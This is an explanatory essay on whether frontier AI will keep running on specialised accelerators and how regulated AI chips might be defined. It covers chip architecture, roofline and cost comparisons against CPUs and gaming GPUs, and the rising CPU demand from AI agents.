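# Will frontier AI keep running on specialised chips, and how should regulated AI chips be defined?

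## What an AI chip is, and in what sense it is specialised

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, these chips power every frontier AI product ("frontier" means the most capable systems at a given time). The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on counting and locating the chips. Anyone who writes such a rule assumes that officials can tell AI chips from other chips and that frontier AI will keep needing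 them.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, arranged in large grids called matrices. To process text, the computer turns each fragment (a token) into a row of numbers and multiplies the rows by one matrix after another. Every matrix multiplication consists of many multiplications and additions of single numbers. Most of these do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic circuits can do thousands of them at once.

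A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of non-whole numbers, and engineers rate a chip by how many it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Jacob Austin and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind in 2025. They estimate that the chip usually reaches only 80 to 85% of that peak. Nvidia's specification sheet lists a peak twice as high, marked with an asterisk, because it includes the gain from a shortcut that works only on matrices with a regular pattern of zeros.

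The rating also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. For example, Google's TPU v5e does 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit ones. Developers have learned to work with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI describes common formats shrinking from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. A quoted speed therefore means little without its precision, and a legal threshold has to account for precision too.

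A chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle when they have to wait for data. The H100 can read or write about 3.35 trillion bytes of memory per second, a rate called its memory bandwidth. Dividing the chip's arithmetic speed by its bandwidth gives roughly 300, so it must perform about 300 operations on each byte it fetches to keep all its circuits busy. For the TPU v5e, the number is about 240.

Matrix multiplication can perform enough operations per byte of data moved to keep an AI chip's arithmetic units busy, which most other computations cannot do. Multiplying a batch of B tokens, each a row of D numbers, by a D by F grid of weights takes 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number, it requires moving 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. B is normally small compared with D and F, so the ratio of operations to bytes is roughly B, and a chip can keep its arithmetic units busy by processing more than about 300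 tokens together. By contrast, multiplying two lists of numbers element by element and adding up the results yields about half an operation per byte, however long the lists are.

Frontier models are also far too large for one chip, so they run on many, which exchange data over links called the interconnect. These links are slower than memory. A TPU v5p reads its own memory at about 2.5 trillion bytes per second but passes data to its neighbours at about 100 billion per axis, some 25 times slower, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*. Ordinary data-centre networking is slower still, at around 25 billion bytes per second for a whole host machine with several chips, so Google wires up to 8,960 of these TPUs directly to one another. In a worked example, Austin and colleagues split one matrix multiplication across two TPUs and find that the link limits the chips' speed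 unless the rows are more than about 8,755 numbers long. The matrices of large models are about that size, so dividing the work is practical, but only by a small margin.

Training and running a model load these parts differently. In training, the computer repeatedly feeds a model text, measures the error in its predictions, passes the error back through all the grids (backpropagation) and adjusts the weights. Only total throughput matters, and batches can be huge. Running a trained model, called inference, must also be fast because someone is waiting for the answer. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* divides inference into two tasks. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the reply one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each token. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research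 institute imec, makes the same division, with the first task straining arithmetic and the second straining bandwidth.

An H100 generating a reply for a single user does about one operation per byte fetched from memory, so it can use at most a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. Operators raise this share by serving many users in one batch, although each user's conversation adds its own data to read. For a model with 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPU v4 chips, each token takes at least about 10 milliseconds because the chips have to read the weights.

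So FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that by this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From general-purpose to single-purpose

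A specialised chip does one kind of work efficiently and other kinds poorly or not at all. This trade-off depends largely on how the designer divides the silicon between circuits that do arithmetic and circuits that control which operations run next. There is no sharp line between specialised and unspecialised chips, but the common types can be roughly ordered by how specialised they are.

The general-purpose processor (CPU) in a laptop or server is at the least specialised end of the range and can run any program. *GPU Architecture*, an online primer, explains that CPU designers devote much of the chip to finishing a single sequence of steps quickly, while GPU designers aim for high total output from many threads running at once. GPUs can also have a wider path to memory. Stanford CS149's lecture *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025) contrasts a CPU's 64-bit path with the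 1,024-bit path of a GPU fitted with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another.

The next chip is the gaming GPU, which draws pictures by doing the same sums for millions of points. This is close enough to matrix arithmetic that researchers adopted graphics chips for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia has since added tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. Codesota's hardware comparison site, *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), lists the RTX 5090 gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory and a speed of about 210 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, which is around a fifth of an H100's.

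Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 keep the GPU's programmable design but add high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast links between chips and much more hardware for matrix arithmetic. They still run scientific simulations and many other parallel programs.

Google went further with the TPU. Its core is a grid of 128 by 128 cells (256 by 256 in the v6e generation). Numbers move through the grid in step, and each cell multiplies, adds and passes the result to the next. A single control unit directs four such grids and 2,048 other arithmetic circuits. How To Scale Your Model attributes much of the chip's efficiency to this low ratio of control to arithmetic, which also makes the chip less suited to work where the next step depends on the data. Matrices narrower than the grid leave part of it unused. A TPU is still programmable, and it both trains and runs models.

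The most specialised chips are built for only one task. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some inference chips perform operations in a fixed order and lack those needed for backpropagation, so training on them is hard. They doubt that this would stop a capable state, which could run the missing operations on other chips or approximate them. Chipmakers also don't usually try to make inference chips bad at training. In April 2026, Google split its TPU line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. This specialisation makes the chips more efficient but rules out very few uses. Vahdat stressed in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company's announcement, that both can run various workloads.

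### The circuit and the market

Most working definitions of an AI chip rely more on whom the chip is sold to than on how it is built. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough case for regulating AI through its hardware, uses "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips intended for AI uses. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of the company's data-centre division, which excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. United States export rules have also used marketing for data centres as a criterion, alongside performance.

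The two criteria can classify a chip differently. By published specifications, the RTX 5090 slightly exceeds Google's TPU v5e in 16-bit arithmetic and has twice the memory. But the TPU's circuit design is much more specialised, and by market it is an AI chip, while the RTX 5090 is a gaming product. The TPU's advantage is its fast links, with which Google connects 256 of the chips directly in a single pod. A market definition reflects such differences with little effort, because fast links mostly go into products for data centres. Its weakness is that a buyer can put gaming cards in a server room, where they do the same arithmetic as before.

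Regulators are drawn to chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are so easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make computing hardware different. A large installation is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, since they are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Their computing power can be counted. Finally, few firms can make them. Epoch AI traces nearly all leading AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, most of their HBM to three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the most advanced lithography machines to one Dutch firm, ASML. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025.

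### How far AI chips stand apart

All four properties are much less useful if AI chips are hard to tell apart from other chips. Separability here means how easily the chips that matter for frontier AI can be distinguished from all others. In 2022 they were clearly distinct. Sastry and colleagues estimated that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of that year's chips at 7 nanometres or below (a label for the most advanced manufacturing generations) and less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They concluded that a rule aimed at AI chips would leave almost all other users' computing unaffected.

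That estimate is now history, as it predates most of the boom. By simple count AI chips are still rare. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* puts generative-AI chips at under 20 million, against about 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds sold in 2025. (Deloitte prints the share as 0.2%, but its own figures give about 0.002%, or one chip in 50,000.)

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took about 12% of the world's production of the most advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) in 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the old 1%, which counted chips rather than wafers, because a large AI chip takes up much more of a wafer than a phone processor does. But it does show that AI chips are no longer a negligible share of the leading factories' output. The same four companies took more than 90% of the HBM, by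 value, and more than 90% of the capacity for the packaging technique that joins HBM to the processor. The memory and packaging therefore distinguished AI chips from other products more clearly than the processor itself did. That could change if makers of other products adopted HBM, or if makers of AI chips found a way to do without it.

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, the five largest designers (Huawei is the fifth) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power. The capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

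AI chips differ widely in performance, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents rather than units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which makes one TPU v7 equal to about 2.3 H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of them. The total has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

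### Three readings and three ways to fail

Scher and Thiergart write in an appendix that most frontier AI work currently uses specialised hardware, but that this may change. They adopt the US export criteria, noting that officials have already had to revise them once, and leave the question of which chips should count to later work, partly because the answer depends on technical advances that are hard to foresee. Some months earlier, Sastry and colleagues had warned that consumer and AI computing might become "less separable over time", and that nothing fundamental rules out training a model on many linked gaming GPUs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications for model training as an unsolved problem.

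The claim that most frontier AI uses specialised hardware can mean several things, and some of the disagreement over whether it will remain true comes from people interpreting it differently. It may mean that most of the computation used to train frontier models happens on AI chips, which is the reading that suits rules triggered by the size of a training run. It may also mean that frontier models mostly run on AI chips once they have been trained. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference, or running models. A year earlier, research and training had the larger share. Ordinary hardware such as a laptop can already run small models, though these are well behind the frontier.

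The last reading is about necessity, meaning the least specialised hardware on which somebody could train or run a frontier model if they had to. Market shares are weak evidence of this, because companies buy what is cheapest for the job, and a chip that costs more to use can still be good enough. This is the reading that matters for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a state with ample money. In their example, splitting a training run between 20 data centres raises its cost by 30%, which they judge would be well within such a state's budget. AI chips could therefore carry out nearly all of the world's AI computation, and a determined government could still manage without them.

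The assumption that frontier AI runs on specialised chips could also fail in more than one way, and each would need a different fix. Frontier AI might move to existing ordinary chips, either because methods change or because someone denied AI chips uses large numbers of CPUs or gaming cards instead. Rules that name AI chips would then fail to cover frontier AI computation. AI servers already contain many CPUs, though in a supporting role. A single AI server rack holds over 4,500 packaged chips, including CPUs, memory and power controllers, according to an industry report covered by I-Connect007, and Google doubled the number of CPU hosts per server for its TPU 8i.

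Ordinary chips might change instead, as makers of CPUs, phones and games consoles build more matrix circuits into their products. A performance threshold that once covered only data-centre hardware would then begin to cover consumer goods. Regulators would have to either license millions of harmless devices or raise the threshold until it excluded real AI chips.

Finally, frontier AI might stay on specialised chips, but on kinds that the rules do not describe. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, reports a widespread belief that running agents will require more specialised chips, and it cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example. Different agent tasks need very different ratios of arithmetic to memory, so one design is unlikely to suit them all. Google's two new TPUs, the 8t and the 8i, already differ in this way. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the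 8i's peak arithmetic speed is about a fifth lower than the 8t's, and its memory bandwidth is about a third higher. An official who ranked the two by operations per second would therefore place the 8i second, even though Google designed it to run its most capable models.

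## Why frontier AI runs on specialised chips

The argument that frontier AI will stay on specialised chips has four premises. Frontier models mostly do dense matrix arithmetic (few of the numbers are zero). Dedicated circuits do this arithmetic with far less energy and money than general-purpose ones. Frontier developers spend enough to fund new chip designs. And researchers have fitted their software and methods to the chips they have. All four are largely true, but some support a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. For example, the energy savings are a reason to use matrix circuits, but chipmakers can also put those in CPUs.

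### How much of the work is matrix arithmetic

Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured the training of BERT, an early Google language model, on Nvidia's V100 chips in *Data Movement Is All You Need*. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to steps such as rescaling rows of numbers, which need little arithmetic but read and write a lot of data.

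Matrix multiplication takes an even smaller share of the running time in some newer models. Many of these are "mixtures of experts", in which a layer holds many sets of weights (the experts) and a small network sends each token to a few of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, puts matrix multiplication at about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, which has no experts, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

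The experts in a mixture-of-experts model perform many small multiplications, which the hardware handles inefficiently. In tests on an Nvidia A100, *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) found that each DeepSeek-V3 expert received too few tokens to fill the chip's matrix circuits, so loading the weights took most of the time. An engineer who treats these small multiplications as one large one can overestimate the chip's efficiency up to tenfold, according to *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026).

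CPUs wouldn't necessarily do better, because much of the lost time goes to moving data, and AI chips have faster memory and links as well as faster arithmetic. Without careful engineering, passing tokens between chips can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. With it, Nvidia reached 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 chip on this model, slightly above the H100's rated 16-bit peak. Matrix arithmetic also still makes up most of the computation in such models by operation count, the measure that *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses.

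### Where the energy goes

A CPU uses energy for much more than arithmetic, because it also has to fetch each instruction, decode it and find the numbers it applies to. Fast designs also predict which instructions will come next and reorder them. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020), adding two 32-bit whole numbers on the 28-nanometre generation of chips takes 63 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), but executing an "add" instruction on an ARM processor takes over 250,000, about 4,000 times as much.

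Designers can spread this overhead by making each instruction do more. Nvidia's V100 has an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third, a total of 128 operations. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by Nvidia's head of research, Dally, puts the overhead at 30,000 femtojoules per instruction. This is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, but only about a quarter of the energy the matrix instruction uses for arithmetic.

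Once a GPU has matrix instructions, a more specialised chip can save little more energy on the multiplication itself. Dally and colleagues estimate that arithmetic accounts for 77% of the energy used by the 16-bit matrix instruction and 87% for an 8-bit version. A dedicated chip such as Google's TPU could therefore use at most 23% or 13% less energy at this step, although it might also move data more efficiently and waste less silicon. The paper recommends adding specialised instructions to programmable processors, including CPUs. This is good evidence that frontier AI will keep running on chips with matrix circuits, but much weaker evidence that those chips will be recognisable as AI chips.

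Moving data also takes a lot of energy. According to the paper's figures for 14-nanometre chips, adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 10 femtojoules. Fetching an 8-bit number takes about 400 femtojoules from a small memory next to the circuit and about 5,600 from a 100-megabyte memory on the same chip. Fetching it from off-chip memory takes even more. An efficient chip therefore has to use each number many times after fetching it, which matrix multiplication allows.

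### The roofline model

Engineers describe the balance between arithmetic and data movement with the roofline model. They call the ratio of operations to bytes moved a task's arithmetic intensity. The highest speed a chip can reach on the task is then

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph, this speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating inference, calls tasks on the slope memory-bound and tasks on the flat part compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point, which for the H100 is the roughly 300 operations per byte given earlier. At 100 operations per byte, an H100 can reach 335 trillion FLOP/s, a third of its peak.

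Producing a reply one token at a time involves little arithmetic per byte moved from memory, even when batching increases the amount. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth between the A100 and the H100. This raised the ridge point, the amount of arithmetic per byte needed to reach the chip's peak speed, and left more of this work memory-bound.

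The model also implies that CPUs are least far behind when a task is memory-bound on both chips, because only bandwidth matters then. Thompson and Spanuth write in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that GPUs often have 5 to 10 times the bandwidth of CPUs. In training, the difference in arithmetic speed matters too. Older comparisons found large gaps even for inference. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) reports that Google's first TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than a server CPU or GPU of its day, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later described AI chips as "tens or even thousands of times" faster and more efficient than CPUs. Server CPUs of that period generally lacked matrix circuits.

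### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the chips average 40% of that peak. Each chip then does about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year, so the run takes about 8,000 H100-years. To finish in three months, the developer needs 32,000 chips. They cost $1.1 billion at the H100's 2022 release price of $34,000, as listed by Epoch AI. At 700 watts each, the figure on Dally's slides, they use about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity during the run.

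Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a 16-bit peak of about 210 trillion FLOP/s, a power rating of 575 watts and a launch price of $1,999. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server CPU from 2024, has 128 cores, a base speed of 2 billion cycles per second, a power rating of 500 watts and a list price of about $12,500. Each core has a matrix unit that does 1,024 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, which gives the chip a peak of 262 trillion FLOP/s. With ordinary vector instructions, which process short lists of 32-bit numbers, each core does only 64 operations per cycle, and the chip's peak is 16 trillion FLOP/s.

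| Chip | Chip-years | Chips for a three-month run | Price of the chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 8,000 | 32,000 | $1.1 billion | 49 GWh |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 38,000 | 150,000 | $0.3 billion | 190 GWh |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, matrix units | 30,000 | 120,000 | $1.5 billion | 130 GWh |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, vector instructions only | 480,000 | 1.9 million | $24 billion | 2,100 GWh |

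The CPU is about 60 times slower than the H100 without its matrix units, which fits CSET's description, but less than four times slower with them. Using the matrix units, the run costs about 40% more in chips than on H100s and takes 2.7 times the electricity. The gaming card is the cheapest option in theory, at just over a quarter of the H100's price for the same peak arithmetic. It needs nearly four times the electricity, but at ordinary power prices the extra electricity costs much less than the amount saved on chips.

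These figures understate the AI chip's advantage over the CPU and the gaming card. They assume that every chip reaches 40% of its peak performance, which is hard even on AI chips. Ivanov and colleagues noted that the reported figure for a well-optimised training program from 2019 was only 30%. Tens of thousands of gaming cards would have to exchange data over much slower links, and if this cut them to 10% of their peak, the run would need 600,000 cards costing $1.2 billion. The H100 is also older than the other two chips, so a current AI chip would compare better. Servers, networking and cooling would add to every total.

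Even so, the example weakens the claim that specialised chips are far cheaper. They clearly save energy, but much of their cost advantage depends on memory and links, which a comparison of peak speeds leaves out. The example also bears on whether specialised chips are necessary, because a state with a billion dollars for H100s could also afford the CPUs or gaming cards. Whether its engineers could make them work together is a separate problem, which depends as much on networks as on processors.

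### Who pays for a new chip

Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of designing a chip at about $80 million for the leading technology of 2018 and $30 million for an older generation. Instead of paying this, a buyer can keep buying CPUs and wait for them to improve. For years this was usually the better choice. While CPU performance per dollar was growing by 48% a year, or about fiftyfold in a decade, a specialised chip soon lost its lead.

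Thompson and Spanuth model the choice between CPUs and specialised chips. With CPUs improving at 48% a year, a specialised chip 100 times faster than a CPU pays off only if the maker produces about 83,000 of them, and a chip twice as fast needs about a million. At 8% a year, the rate they give for 2008 to 2013, those numbers fall to 15,000 and 81,000.

AI chips easily pass these thresholds. An $80 million design costs about $100 per chip when spread over the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Even if a modern design cost ten times as much, it would add only about $1,000 to a chip that may sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Developers also have a strong reason to pay for better chips, because computing makes up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, according to Epoch AI.

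The shift to specialised chips can reinforce itself. For decades, sales of CPUs paid for better CPUs, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle now runs in reverse. As demanding users move to specialised chips, less money goes into improving CPUs, and the slower progress gives other users a reason to leave. They expect computing to split into a fast lane of work that runs on specialised chips and a slow lane of work that stays on CPUs. Work suits specialised chips if it is parallel and regular, needs few memory accesses per calculation and can use imprecise numbers. Databases are a large market, but they still run on CPUs because their calculations are poorly suited to specialised hardware.

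Training language models has most of these traits, although mixture-of-experts models are less regular than older designs. The economic argument is probably the strongest of the four as long as AI spending stays high. However, regulators cannot use it to predict the next chip design, because the same spending can fund chips that differ greatly from today's.

### Whether the gains could run out

Specialisation might stop delivering improvements. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) split the progress of specialised chips into gains from better transistors and gains from better design. They calculate the design gain by dividing a chip's total gain by the gain expected from its transistors alone. Chips built for mining Bitcoin improved about 510-fold between 2012 and 2016, with transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and design for a factor of only 1.7.

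The pattern was similar for video decoders and for GPUs running games. Moving to a new kind of chip brought a large jump, and then nearly all the progress came from better transistors. Design contributed more for neural networks on reprogrammable chips, with gains of up to sixfold, but the field was young and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected progress to slow. They assumed 5-nanometre transistors would be the last generation and predicted that these chips would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster before reaching a limit, the "accelerator wall".

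Factories have since moved to processes smaller than 5 nanometres, and Nvidia's AI chips have kept improving. A later version of Dally's slides, published by the National Academies, shows a 5,000-fold increase in peak inference speed over 12 years, with the B200 five times faster than the H100. These gains show that a forecast tied to one generation of transistors can quickly become outdated, though they do not refute Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who made no forecast for data-centre GPUs running AI.

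The sources of Nvidia's gains partly support their argument, however, because most are steps that a chipmaker can take only once. Nvidia's talk *Heeding Huang's Law* breaks down the first 1,000-fold increase, up to the H100. It attributes a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, about 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to the shortcut for matrices with a regular pattern of zeros.

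Smaller number formats are the clearest example of a speed gain that is mostly in the past. The switch from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers offered three doublings of speed, roughly. Epoch AI expects formats to shrink little further, if at all. A 4-bit number can have only 16 different values, and even if developers managed with 2 bits, speed would only roughly double once more.

Slower progress would not by itself let CPUs catch up, though, because they lag mostly in current performance rather than in how fast they improve. Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that their 32-bit arithmetic speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The historical doubling time for CPUs is 2.3 years. AI chips pulled ahead through matrix circuits and shorter number formats, and they would keep that lead even if those improvements stopped. CPUs also depend on the same transistors as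 AI chips. An article on SIGARCH's blog *Computer Architecture Today* points out that limits on how much of a chip can be powered at once will restrict parallel chips just as they restrict general-purpose ones.

If AI chips stopped improving while CPUs improved by 8% a year, a CPU 60 times slower than an AI chip would need about 53 years to catch up. Even at the old CPU rate of 48% a year, it would need more than ten years.

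CPU makers can close the gap with AI chips much faster by copying the features that created it, as Intel has done with its matrix units. If AI chips stopped improving for a long time, CPU makers would have time to do this. Ordinary processors would then probably contain more AI circuitry, even if AI chips remained the best choice for frontier work.

### The hardware lottery

The final premise concerns software and research methods. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but CPUs handled large matrix multiplications badly, and the field favoured methods based on logical rules. Neural networks succeeded only after researchers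 began training them on graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Researchers now design models for the chips they have. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the developers fitted each design decision to the constraints of their hardware, for example by using 8-bit numbers in training. Chipmakers in turn build for the models that already exist. Hooker notes that a chip takes two to three years to develop and is worth building only if the use it is designed for lasts more than three years. She therefore considers matrix multiplication a safe target for chip designers.

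This makes it hard to try anything else. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to generative AI. It warns that developers may commit to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

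Lock-in is a good reason to expect frontier AI to keep running on specialised chips over the next few years. A new method has to compete with transformers on hardware built for transformers, and its supporters must rewrite software that others have spent years tuning. Many new methods will fail under these conditions, even if they would do better on different chips.

But the same argument makes it harder to infer what AI requires from what developers use. If today's methods prevailed partly because they suited the available hardware, their success on AI chips is poor evidence that no good method could run on something else. Hooker argues that researchers have tested the alternatives to these methods much less thoroughly, and on less suitable machines. She does not claim to know of a better method, and says her examples are not meant to show that neural networks are the wrong path.

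Regulators would get more warning of a shift to new hardware than of a shift to chips already in use. Hooker expects hardware based on new materials to take 10 to 20 years to develop, which would leave plenty of time to rewrite a rule. But the move from CPUs to GPUs began when researchers found a new use for graphics processors that companies were already selling to gamers. If someone discovered a competitive method that suited CPUs, developers could likewise start using it on existing machines, before any change in chip designs or sales alerted officials.

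## Could ordinary processors take over?

Sales of server CPUs rose sharply in 2026, largely because of AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task over many steps. An agent consists of a model and a lot of ordinary software around it, and the CPUs mainly run the ordinary software. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, writes that agents "can run much more efficiently on CPUs than they can on GPUs". If that were true of the models themselves, rules on AI chips would soon cover much less of frontier AI.

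### What CPUs do for an agent

When an agent fixes a bug, its model writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test. A CPU carries out the command and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. CPUs also schedule these steps, pass data between agents and send requests to the model. The model usually runs on a GPU or another AI chip, so the work alternates between the two kinds of chip.

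To run commands safely, each agent needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. For the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), the files for one sandbox take up 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes. Developers also need sandboxes for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. In *ARL-Tangram* (2026), GPUs generate the attempts and update the weights, while CPUs run the commands and the tests that score the result. Amazon's system for this kind of training has run as many as 11,858 sandboxes at once, according to *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

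In *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025) measured how long agents spend using tools. The authors were at Georgia Tech and at Intel, which sells CPUs. They ran five agent programs on a machine with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU.

| Program | Task | Main tool | Time spent on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Answering questions from documents | Exhaustive search of 305 GB of text | 84.5–90.6% of the total |
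| SWE-Agent | Writing code | Running commands and Python programs | 43.8–78.7% of the total |
| LangChain | Answering questions from the web | Web search, then a summariser | Up to 4.2 seconds for search and 3.5 for summaries; either can exceed half the total |
| ChemCrow | Chemistry research | Searching for papers | 4.0–10.1 seconds, in runs of 12.6–18.8 seconds |
| Toolformer | Mathematics problems | An online calculator | 1.4–1.7 seconds, against 1 second for the model's first step |

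The highest of these figures, nearly 91%, is the maximum for one program on a task that requires searching a huge collection of text without shortcuts. Tom's Hardware's *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* wrongly presents it as CPUs' share of all delay.

Time spent on tools is also a poor measure of how much work CPUs do. Toolformer and ChemCrow spend much of that time waiting for other people's websites. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues recorded an agent doing 39 computing tasks, then replayed the recordings at different CPU speeds and subtracted the model's time. Running the cores 2.2 times as fast made the rest of the work only 1.15 times as fast for one agent, and 1.34 times as fast for eight agents at once. Some tasks depend on the CPU much more. The same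 paper cites an experiment in which going from two cores to eight made a question-answering agent 13 times faster.

Energy is a better guide. In a revised version of their paper, titled *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj and colleagues used two other machines, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia workstation GPU, the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and an H200. On the second machine, the CPU used 61% of the energy above idle in the document search, but only 10 to 33% for the coding agent and 11 to 18% for the calculator. Coding is probably the closest of the five to what frontier agents do. Most of the models tested were small, and a frontier model does far more arithmetic per token, so the CPU's share would probably be even lower.

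The experiments also suggest why companies are buying more CPUs. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, the average model call took only 6% longer on the H200 GPU, but running a command took 94% longer on the Grace CPU. The GPUs, which are more expensive, then sit idle until the CPUs finish.

### The rise in demand

By early 2026 server CPUs were scarce. Quartz reported waits of up to six months for some Intel models and price rises of more than 10% in China. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in January that six months earlier, cloud companies had been asking for more powerful CPUs but not necessarily for more of them. Agents were one cause of the shortage, along with Intel's manufacturing problems and a memory shortage that led customers to buy early. The CPU shortage eventually showed up in AMD's server sales, which more than doubled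 to both cloud companies and other businesses in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

The most dramatic figures are forecasts. *The Great Rebalance*, by the market research firm TrendForce, says AI data centres now have about one CPU for every four to eight GPUs, and predicts one for every one or two GPUs where agents are the main use. It also cites an estimate by Arm, which designs and sells CPUs, that data centres for agents will need 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt of power instead of 30 million. With the two new Intel server chips that TrendForce describes, 120 million cores would draw roughly 190 to 300 megawatts. That would still leave most of the gigawatt for AI chips, memory, networking and cooling.

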